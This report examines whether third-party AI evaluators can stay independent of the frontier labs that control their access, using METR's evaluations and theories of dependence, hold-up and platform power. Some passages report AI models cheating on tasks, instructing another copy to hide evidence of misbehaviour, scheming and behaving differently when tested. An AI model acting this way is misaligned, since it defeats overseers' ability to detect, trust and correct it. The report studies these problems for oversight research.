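# Can third-party AI evaluators stay independent of the frontier labs they depend on?

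## What third-party evaluators do and what they need from the labs

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI company's models, or reviews the company's claims about their safety, from outside the company. Most of this work concerns a few frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The labs also test their own models, and with a major release each publishes a system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 both appeared in July 2026. The usual argument for outside evaluation is that a company has an interest in the results when it tests its own product.

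The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, sorts evaluators' work by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An evaluator may confirm a lab's own tests, by rerunning them or by checking whether they measure what the lab believes they measure. It may probe the model with its own methods. Or it may provide expertise the lab lacks, in biosecurity for instance. Providing expertise is closer to consultancy, so independence matters mainly when an evaluator is confirming tests or probing a model and the public relies on the findings.

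### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluators are research organisations that specialise in risks from advanced AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is known for measuring "time horizons". It gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Transluce examines the tests themselves. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce committed to review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward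 hacking, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task.

Commercial firms do similar work. Irregular, a security company, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in a round of outside testing that included offensive cyber skills. Governments also have evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models could help someone misuse chemistry, biology or computer code, and whether safeguards withstand attack. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one method, in which an AI agent searches a target computer system for a hidden "flag". The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

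### One evaluation, from invitation to publication

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is a useful case because METR published a dated log of it from 4 to 14 November 2025.

OpenAI chooses which outside experts to invite, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, OpenAI gives them models and information it already plans to make public, and it grants deeper access when it thinks an evaluation needs it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves it to developers to engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

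OpenAI also chose the model version and the dates. On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, a saved copy of a model still in development. The next day OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Another checkpoint arrived on 7 November. On the 11th METR learned that this was the final version, and on the 12th that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR produced its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. Labs often finish models late and in a hurry, so none of this implies bad faith, but METR had to adjust to every change of plan.

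UK AISI estimates that its lightest tier of testing, which is automated, takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Its deepest tier takes several weeks and uses expert attackers and sometimes studies with human participants. METR received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, one week before release, which is enough time for only the lightest tier. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names METR, Apollo Research and CAISI as evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

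OpenAI also decided how much access METR got. METR could read reasoning traces, but without "zero data retention", under which the lab keeps no copy of what the tester sends. Evaluators care about this because a test loses its value once its questions leak into training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, treat privacy as a concern on both sides, since labs want to protect their systems and evaluators want to protect their unpublished test sets. METR analysed 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped to cover all its main runs in future.

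METR also needed internal information from OpenAI. On 5 November it sent the company a list of questions, and five days later it had answers to the most critical ones. OpenAI stated, among other things, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. From its own measurements, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It relied partly on OpenAI's statements when it judged that further development along the existing trend would pose low risk.

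Finally, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and not try to change conclusions about safety, and it reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It repeated the warning in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, although by then OpenAI was providing the final model, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning traces.

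### Three dependencies

A third-party evaluator depends on the lab for access to the model and internal data, and often for money or its equivalent. Some of these are much easier to replace than others.

Of the things evaluators need from the labs, money is the easiest to replace. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some evaluators decline such payment. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model time from them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair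 pay, as their counterparts in older industries do.

Public access can partly replace the access that labs grant to evaluators. After release, anyone can query a model through its public interface, and some developers publish the model itself for download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done with no company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families that anyone can download. So evaluation without permission is possible, but METR's listed examples don't cover the labs whose cooperation it needs.

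Labs' internal data has no good substitute, and evaluators rely on it when their own tests fail. In METR's (2026) tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

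### What the public interface cannot show

The public interface is a decent fallback for evaluators studying what a released model can do, but a poor one for studying how the lab trained the model or uses it in-house.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a finished model that schemes would escape detection if it chose its moments well and testers could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. The same tendency might still be visible earlier in training. It adds that labs intervene during training. A lab that sees alarming reasoning in the model's traces might respond by training it on examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the traces to look clean. A user of the finished model sees the clean traces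 but cannot tell how they came about.

Apollo Research acknowledges that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to catch during training, and that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in the wild. It also has a stake in the argument, because it plans to carry out these assessments itself. But evaluators would need internal records even if scheming were not a concern, because only the lab has the evidence needed to support claims about what it noticed during training and how it responded.

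Internal use raises a similar problem. Labs run new models in-house, often long before release, and Apollo Research warns that these models might have wider permissions to change code and run commands, despite having had less testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example whether its monitors cover every deployment. Outside evaluators cannot check those procedures by querying the model.

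For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them. But if a later model produced fewer such incidents, it could be behaving better or concealing its misbehaviour better. METR thinks tests before release cannot determine which, because finding out "requires deep access to internal systems".

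Experimental evidence supports the worry that surface behaviour misleads. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model reasoned about being evaluated raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary users could not have run this experiment because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

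Labs have reasons to limit what they share with evaluators. Competitors could use large numbers of reasoning traces to train their own models, and someone who has learned the details of a training method cannot unlearn them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary", but the lab usually decides what is necessary.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

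Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if the company it examines does not influence its judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would believe this to be the case. UK AISI makes a similar distinction when it says third-party evaluation removes "real or perceived conflicts or biases".

An evaluator can be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. METR's statement that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions is evidence of independence in fact, though readers have to take it largely on trust. OpenAI's legal power to block some conclusions damaged independence in appearance whether or not OpenAI used it. An evaluator with impeccable formal safeguards might still soften a finding, or never ask an awkward question, because it wants to be invited to test the next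 model, and this is harder to spot.

Business scholars study a similar relationship on digital platforms. A complementor is a firm whose product depends on another firm's platform and adds value to it. The orchestrator is the firm that decides who may take part and on what terms. An app developer needs the phone maker's software and app store, much as an evaluator needs the lab's model, and the larger party can change the terms in both cases. OpenAI itself writes of strengthening a "safety ecosystem". The comparison is a natural one because researchers have studied dependent app developers for far longer than dependent evaluators. It is imperfect because a good app makes a phone more attractive, while a good evaluation may give the public a reason to distrust the model.

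### From short tests to embedded evaluators

In March 2023 METR, then a project called ARC Evals, published an evaluation of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Testing models shortly before release became common, but by January 2025 METR was arguing that this was not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses.

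Anthropic later pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the lab with access to some or most of its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

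Embedding gives evaluators some of the internal data they lacked, but it also brings them closer to the people they examine, which may make it harder to stay independent. Three protections might help. Mandated access, a legal right to examine a system without the company's consent, would reduce the lab's control over models and data. Pooled funding pays evaluators from a common fund, so that no company pays its own examiner. It works best with assignment, in which someone other than the examined company picks the evaluator. Rotation replaces the examiner after a fixed term to limit the familiarity that builds up when the same people keep examining the same company, but it doesn't provide access or money.

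## What theories of dependence predict about evaluators

Whether mandated access, pooled funding or rotation would help depends on how a lab's control over access lets it influence what an evaluator writes. Sociologists and economists have studied how this kind of control becomes influence since the 1960s, first between people, then between companies and their suppliers, and more recently between app developers and platforms. Their theories help identify where pressure on an evaluator would come from, what it would look like from outside, and which protection would relieve it, but they cannot establish whether a given evaluator is independent.

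### Power as the other side's dependence

Most of this work starts from a theory by the sociologist Richard Emerson. His paper *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) objects to calling people or groups powerful in general, since someone can dominate one partner and give way to another. In his account, A depends more on B the more A wants something B controls, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). Each side usually has some power over the other, and he calls the difference the "power advantage".

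Only the lab can give an evaluator access to its unreleased models and internal records. The lab wants a credible outside opinion, but it can ask any of several evaluators or release the model without an outside opinion. This gives the lab the advantage, though less of one over METR, whose time-horizon figures are hard to replace.

Emerson defined power as potential influence. It becomes visible only when the stronger party makes a demand that the weaker party would rather refuse. METR reported that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions. That is evidence about what OpenAI asked for on that occasion, but what METR would have done under real pressure remains unknown.

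Emerson also described cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values until complying no longer hurts. He thought this might explain how children absorb their parents' rules. The imbalance of power remains, so the weaker party is still exposed to the next demand. An evaluator going through this would not feel any pressure. It might come to find the lab's preferred wording more balanced, or decide that certain questions were not worth asking. It could then sincerely report that it was independent, so asking evaluators whether labs influence them would not reveal the problem.

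Emerson derived four ways to rebalance a relationship, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

- The weaker party can want the resource less. An evaluator could test only public models, at the price of losing the internal evidence.
- It can look for the resource elsewhere. Working with several labs helps an evaluator survive a break with one of them, but no other lab has OpenAI's training records.
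- It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship. Emerson observed that people often do this by conferring status, which costs the giver little. For an evaluator that would mean praise, which is a poor route to independence.
- It can join with others, so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go. Evaluators could agree on minimum terms and refuse to work below them.

The last of these matters more as the field grows. Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with and so play as equals. If a third child moves in and befriends only one of them, the child with the new friend gains power over the other. New evaluators likewise give a lab more alternatives, which weakens the existing evaluators unless they act together.

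Emerson treated authority as a special case of coalition. A dean can require a lecturer to hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand, but cannot make the lecturer polish the dean's car. A law on access would give evaluators similarly limited authority.

### Dependence between organisations

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's idea to organisations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, and their approach became known as resource dependence theory. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, summarise the three factors they thought make one organisation dependent on another: how important the resource is, how much discretion the provider has over it, and how few alternatives there are.

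A supplier's power also depends on its discretion over who gets the resource. Every organisation needs electricity, as Jaquette points out, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to supply it. Mandated access would put labs in roughly the same position, still controlling something evaluators need but no longer able to decide who gets it.

Pfeffer and Salancik also divide a resource's importance into two parts, the share of an organisation's inputs it makes up and whether the organisation could carry on without it. This distinction explains how an evaluator such as METR can refuse the labs' money and still depend on them.

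Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, rank the ways an organisation can manage its dependence on another from least to most constraining: keeping several suppliers, growing, joining an association, forming an alliance, giving a representative of the other organisation a board seat, and merging. The board seat is a form of co-optation that gives the outsider a stake in the organisation's survival, and the organisation gives up some control in return.

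Embedded evaluation looks much like co-optation by the lab. A lab that faces public distrust brings potential critics inside, where they get information and gain a reason to want the arrangement to last. The lab need not be acting cynically, and it may change as a result too. But the theory is a reason to watch the evaluator's loyalties as well as its access. Hiring away an evaluator's staff would be closer to a merger than to co-optation.

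Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, argue that later scholars neglected the book's most distinctive idea, that an organisation faces conflicting demands from many others at once. Evaluators answer to donors, governments and readers as well as to labs. A sceptical donor can counter a lab's influence, because an evaluator that softens a report to please the lab may lose the donor's funding. If so, an evaluator would yield to labs most on points that its other audiences cannot see. But Leicht warns, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations, which opponents can present as a conflict of interest.

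Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called this theory more of an appealing metaphor than a basis for testable research. Wry and colleagues reviewed every article in 29 journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011. They found that most citations were ceremonial, although studies of mergers, alliances and boards had largely supported the book's hypotheses. Davis and Cobb criticise the original evidence because it compared whole industries. For instance, Pfeffer and Salancik reported patterns in how competitors shared directors, but US law had banned the practice since 1914. The data probably counted drug companies and paint makers as competitors because both were classed as "chemicals". More importantly for evaluators, studies of mergers and boards do not test whether a dependent examiner softens its judgement.

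Casciaro and Piskorski improved the theory by separating power imbalance from mutual dependence, which Pfeffer and Salancik had treated as one. Power imbalance is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum. Among US public companies from 1985 to 2000, they found that mutual dependence drove mergers between industries and power imbalance hindered them. Gulati and Sytch (2007) attribute this result to the weaker firm being better able to overcome a stronger partner's resistance when both sides need each other.

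Suppose dependence is scored from 0 to 10. If the evaluator scores 5 and the lab scores 1, the gap is 4. The gap is the same if they score 9 and 5, but now the lab would suffer badly if the relationship broke down, so it has a reason to compromise. One way to strengthen evaluators is therefore to make labs need them more, for example through regulators or insurers that insist on an outside report. But such a rule doesn't make a lab need any particular evaluator. If the lab can choose which one to use, the rule may mainly enlarge the market for lenient evaluators, so it matters who assigns evaluators to labs.

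### Hold-up and lock-in

Economists reached similar conclusions by asking what happens after one partner makes an investment that is useful only to the other. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, just enough to cover $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500, because that is all the next-best customer at that site would pay. The printer could lose up to $2,000 a day to this tactic, known as hold-up. Without a second customer, the printer could lose up to $3,000 a day, because the only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere, where it is worth $1,000 a day after running costs.

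An embedded evaluator makes investments of this kind when it learns a lab's internal tools, builds tests that run on the lab's systems and commits staff for months. Little of this is useful at another lab. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses because they cannot tolerate delays, whereas book publishers generally own none because they can use a press anywhere in the country. A review of how one lab monitors its models is more like the newspaper press, and more exposed to hold-up than an automated test that runs through a standard interface, which is like the book press.

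Klein and colleagues also expect firms that fear hold-up to invest less in anything specific to one partner. Evaluators might therefore stick to generic tests and avoid deeper work tailored to one lab. The fear of hold-up would then do damage even if no lab ever exploited its position, and the only sign would be a shortage of certain kinds of evaluation.

In principle, each side can threaten the other. A printer, for example, can threaten to withdraw its press just before a deadline. Evaluators have little of this leverage as long as labs can release models without their evaluations. They would have more if a law required their report before release.

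The remedies Klein and colleagues discuss are hard to apply to evaluators. Joint ownership would end the hold-up, but it would make the evaluator part of the lab. A detailed long-term contract could help, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as confidential and what counts as adequate access, and court cases are slow. Most businesses therefore also rely on an informal sanction: they stop doing business with a partner who behaves badly. In AI evaluation, it is mostly the lab that can use this sanction.

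*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) examines markets where leaving a supplier is costly and contracts cover only the near future. Suppliers compete hard for new customers and then exploit them once they are locked in, a pattern the paper calls "bargain-then-ripoff". By this logic, a lab would offer good terms at first, to attract evaluators with strong reputations, and tighten them later. The second and third agreements between a lab and its embedded evaluators will therefore be better evidence than the first of whether evaluators can stay independent. OpenAI's pilot is an imperfect example of generous opening terms because it offered less access than Altman had promised.

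Lock-in can also work against labs. Farrell and Klemperer describe network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. METR's time horizons are useful partly because they cover so many companies' models, so a lab that dropped out would be conspicuous. This does not protect a private review of one lab's procedures.

### Platforms as a special case

Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2018) define an ecosystem as a set of firms that rely on one another in ways that ordinary market purchases cannot replace, and that coordinate through roles with similar rules for everyone in the same role. The reliance can run in one direction. For instance, evaluators need access to an unreleased model to evaluate it, but the model works without their evaluation.

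AI evaluation fits only part of this definition, because labs negotiate terms with evaluators one by one. This makes retaliation easier, since a lab can exclude a critic by letting a single agreement lapse, whereas under common rules it would have to break a rule, and others might notice. Common rules are not enough on their own, however. In a later article, Jacobides and colleagues warn that ecosystems can solve some failures of cooperation and create others.

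Cutolo and Kenney (2021), in *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs*, apply Emerson's theory to businesses that operate on digital platforms. They trace the imbalance of power to the economics and technical design of platforms, so it exists even when the platform owner behaves well. Labs' power over evaluators likewise does not depend on what their executives intend. Researchers have measured how this kind of dependence affects app developers and online sellers.

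### When the examined company picks the examiner

Even an honest evaluator can contribute to a misleading public record if the lab chooses among evaluators. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this problem for credit-rating agencies, which bond sellers hire to rate their bonds. An agency earns its fee only if the seller buys its rating, but it risks its reputation if it inflates one. Sellers can collect several ratings and buy the most favourable, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, competition among agencies can make the market less efficient because it makes shopping around easier. The model also predicts worse ratings inflation in booms and when more investors are trusting.

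A lab that can withhold reports can raise its chance of getting a reassuring one by hiring more evaluators, even if all of them are honest. Suppose a model's safety is doubtful and each evaluator has a 50% chance of reaching a reassuring conclusion, independently of the others. The lab's chance of having at least one reassuring report to publish rises from 50% with one evaluator to 75% with two and about 94% with four.

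Labs do not shop for evaluations this freely. METR publishes its own reports, and a lab that commissioned many evaluations and released only one would attract questions. But OpenAI chooses whom to invite and sees a draft before publication, and Leicht notes that developers decide which results to feature in their system cards. The natural remedies are to have someone other than the lab assign the evaluator and to require publication of every report a lab commissions. Adding more evaluators without either remedy could make the problem worse.

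### A worked example of candour

A small model helps to show how these mechanisms combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an evaluator finds something that a lab would prefer not to see in print. If the evaluator reports it candidly, the lab ends its access with probability p. Access is worth V a year to the evaluator. The evaluator values next year's access at dV, where the discount factor d is less than 1, the following year's at d²V, and so on. These terms add up to dV/(1 − d), so the expected cost of candour is p times that amount. If the evaluator softens the finding instead, outsiders discover this with probability q, and the evaluator loses credibility worth L. It therefore reports candidly if

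qL > p × dV/(1 − d).

With V = 1 and d = 0.8, future access is worth 4. If p and q are both 0.1, L must exceed 4, so the evaluator's credibility must be worth more than four times its yearly access. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change from the starting case | What moves | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| Two equally valuable labs that do not retaliate together | V at stake falls to 0.5 | 2 |
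| Mandated access | p falls to 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Pooled funding, if money makes up 30% of V | V falls to 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Disclosure of limits | q rises to 0.2 | 2 |
| Rotation, with four years of the term left | the horizon shortens | 2.4 |
| Rotation, in the final year | the horizon ends | 0 |

These figures can't be used to rank the protections. Mandated access comes out well because the example assumes that it cuts the risk of retaliation tenfold, but an actual law might do much less if labs could delay access or provide poor data. The model is more useful for showing when each protection doesn't help. Pooled funding does nothing for an evaluator that already takes no money from labs, and a second lab doesn't help if it sees criticism of its rival as a warning and denies the evaluator access too.

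Rotation helps most in the final year, and only if the evaluator can gain nothing more from that lab. If the evaluator can return permanently after a two-year cooling-off period, the threshold in the final year is about 2.6 instead of zero. Short contracts are no substitute for rotation, because a lab can decide whether to renew one based on what it thought of the last report, whereas rotation ends the relationship whatever the evaluator writes.

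Embedding raises V, because deeper access is worth more to the evaluator, and lowers q, because outsiders find it harder to check claims about internal records. Both changes raise the threshold for L. If V doubles to 2 and q halves to 0.05, L must exceed 16. Embedding may still be worthwhile, since it lets evaluators report things they could not otherwise see, but they need more protection as their access deepens.

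Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one reason q might be low. Some assessors base public conclusions on private facts that they don't disclose, a practice Buck calls "evidence-laundering", with no insult intended. Readers can see that the evaluator was reassured but cannot judge whether it should have been. V also varies between organisations. Buck says Redwood depends little on official relationships with AI developers, and that losing them would be a setback but would not threaten its existence.

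The model treats an evaluator as a calculating business, though many evaluators are nonprofits whose staff care about the dangers they study. Such people value candour for its own sake, which makes them harder to sway. But they may also value access more highly, because they want to be able to test a truly dangerous AI model when one arrives, and this gives them a defensible reason to overlook a smaller problem. The model also leaves out Emerson's cost reduction, in which the evaluator softens its findings without noticing that it has made a choice.

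### Where the comparison with app developers breaks down

A platform owner that exploits an app developer usually wants money, such as a higher commission. A lab that exploits an evaluator would more likely want it to stay silent or soften its language, and neither shows up in a price.

The other difference favours evaluators. An app is useful even to people who never consider its developer's independence, but an evaluator's product is its credibility with outsiders. If a lab visibly captures its evaluator, the evaluator's endorsement becomes worthless to the lab too. Piskorski and Casciaro found a related pattern in the profit rates of American industries from 1977 to 1992. When two sides depend heavily on each other, the stronger side can shrink their joint gains so much by treating the weaker side unfairly that it ends up worse off than if they had equal power.

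How much this restrains a lab depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose a softened report is worth G to the lab, outsiders notice the interference with probability r, and the lab then loses credible evaluations worth K. The lab expects to gain from interfering if G > rK. With G = 1 and K = 10, it expects to gain when r is 5% and to lose when r is 20%. A lab therefore has good reason to leave its evaluators alone if customers or regulators watch closely, if it expects to need credible reports for years, and if it could not easily find another evaluator with the same standing.

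A lab gains from an evaluator that only appears independent when the audience is trusting, interference is hard to see and bad news would be damaging. Self-censorship suits such a lab best, because the lab never has to make a request that someone could discover. This gain is likely to be largest when a model is dangerous and its release is worth a great deal, which is also when the public most needs an honest report. A lab's interest in its evaluators' reputation therefore protects their independence in ordinary times but may not do so in a crisis.

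Evaluators have some power of their own because they confer legitimacy, but Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy mattered mainly when the organisation granting it also controlled information or material resources. Evaluators could increase that power by giving poor marks to labs that refuse access, but Buck thinks this can hurt their credibility. The website AI Lab Watch initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the site less credible.

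Labs may sometimes want alarming results. Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that alarming findings about a model's capabilities may serve as advertising, and that labs can amplify them through the access they grant. Dependence might then lead evaluators to emphasise capabilities and play down misbehaviour or poor safeguards.

### Predictions to check

If these theories apply to AI evaluators, several things should be visible in the record, though some are much easier to observe than others.

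- Evaluators soften their wording. Final reports would be milder than drafts, or milder than the same evaluator's reports on companies it does not depend on. METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models offer a possible comparison, although the models themselves differ.
- Evaluators censor themselves. They would avoid certain questions before any lab objected, most of all questions that no outsider could check. This leaves almost no paper trail, so the best evidence would come from former staff or from incidents that an evaluator could have caught and did not look for.
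- Labs select friendly evaluators. Those that published critical findings would get fewer invitations, shorter notice or less access the next time. Dates and contracts can show this, provided that someone publishes them.
- Evaluators lose their outside options. Over time, more of their staff, tools and income would serve a single lab, and they would do less work that needs no permission.
- Terms get worse after the first agreement, once evaluators have invested in a lab's systems.

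The theories would be hard to defend if evaluators repeatedly published findings that hurt a lab and the lab renewed their access on the same terms. A single case would prove little, since a lab can tolerate criticism that does it no harm.

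## What studies of app, retail and data platforms found about dependent firms

Researchers can't test these predictions statistically on AI evaluators, because there are too few evaluators and too many of their dealings with the labs are private. Online platforms offer far more data. Amazon, Apple and Google host millions of products and apps from other firms, which economists call complementors. The platforms sometimes launch competing products of their own, known as platform-owner entry. Each launch has a date, so researchers can compare how complementors behaved before and after it.

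### Amazon and its sellers

Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, sampled 163,853 products that only third-party sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. By April 2014 Amazon itself was selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It tended to choose products with strong sales and good reviews, which suggests it wanted the profits more than to improve weak parts of its shop.

Zhu and Liu used propensity-score matching because Amazon chose successful products, which would skew a simple comparison with the rest. They estimated how likely Amazon was to start selling each product, based on traits such as price, sales rank and ratings, and paired each product it had started selling with a similar one it had not. More than 40% of sellers in each group stopped offering the product within ten months, but the share was 6 percentage points higher for products Amazon had started selling. Those products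 also sold better, and customers paid less for shipping.

Zhu and Liu then compared 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones, using a design called difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a weak Christmas season, but it works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. By this measure, affected sellers cut the number of products they listed by 24.1%, although Amazon had started competing with them on only 1.6 of their products on average. They also became slightly less likely to use Amazon's delivery service.

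Zhu and Liu had only two snapshots, so they could not check whether the groups had been moving in parallel before Amazon entered. If Amazon tends to enter when a seller is at its peak, part of the decline would have happened anyway. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

Amazon was less likely to enter where sellers put more work into the site. Each extra customer question that sellers answered per month went with about 10% lower odds of entry. This seems to contradict the theory of hold-up, in which investing in one partner leaves a firm exposed, but answering questions is continuing work that Amazon would have had to take over, unlike a one-off investment such as a printing press. Zhu and Liu cannot tell whether Amazon wanted to avoid that work or to keep sellers motivated to do it. Either explanation suggests that an evaluator is harder to replace if its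 work needs continuing expert effort than if it has built a test that the lab can copy and run itself.

### Android developers under threat

Dependent firms may also react before the platform owner acts. To study this, Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, used Apple's launches on the iPhone to identify times when Google had become more likely to enter a market on Android, its phone platform, but had not yet done so. They counted 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple began competing with its own app developers. Google entered the same market on Android in 84% of these cases, and Apple was first in 80% of the cases where both entered. These figures imply that when Apple moved first, Google followed about four times in five, so Android developers had good reason to worry.

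The main analysis covers three markets: flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, a feature that locks a device to a single app. Compared with other apps in the same category, threatened apps had 5.1% less innovation and their prices rose by 1.8%. Their developers released 4% more updates for their other apps and 3% to 10% more new apps. Developers whose popular apps were threatened instead increased innovation on them by 7.8%. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that such developers want to be strong competitors if Google stays out of the market and attractive takeover targets if it enters.

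This is the closest finding in the app studies to the self-censorship predicted for evaluators, because developers changed what they worked on without Google asking them to. The effects were small, though, and Apple's launches also gave developers information unrelated to Google's plans. A developer who saw Apple build a free flashlight into its phones might have concluded that people would soon stop paying for flashlight apps, whatever Google did.

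### Google Photos

Other research linked platform owners' entry to more innovation. Google released Photos, an app for organising and editing pictures, without advance notice on 28 May 2015. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for about three months before and after the release. They searched the apps' release notes for words such as "new" and "feature" to separate major updates from bug fixes.

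After the release, the monthly probability of a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points more for photography apps than for entertainment apps. The abstract of the published version, *Does Platform Owner’s Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, calls this a 9.6% increase. That greatly understates the change, because the average monthly probability across the whole sample was only 1.8%.

Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. Developers might have been racing to keep up with Google, or Photos might have drawn users' attention to photography apps in general. Ratings of rival apps did not fall, which is evidence against a race. The apps did receive more reviews, and when they added the growth in reviews to a model of updates after the release, the gap between the two groups shrank from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points. Extra attention may therefore explain part of the effect, although a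 major update can itself prompt users to write reviews. Because the study covers a single launch in a single category, anything else that happened to photography apps that summer would also look like an effect of Photos.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the platform owners did different things. Amazon sold the same item as its sellers, so customers had little reason to keep buying from those sellers. Google Photos differed from many related apps and could bring them new users. Wen and Zhu studied a period in which Google had launched nothing, so there was no new Google app to attract attention. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a developer can release more updates while earning less.

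*Sherlocking* (Leyden 2026) offers the best evidence that these differences matter. The title is developers' slang for Apple copying an app, after its Sherlock search tool absorbed the functions of an independent app called Watson. Leyden studied 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple entered a market in its App Store, using similar apps on Google's store as the comparison group. This design is stronger than comparing photography apps with entertainment apps, because the apps on the two stores serve the same kind of customer.

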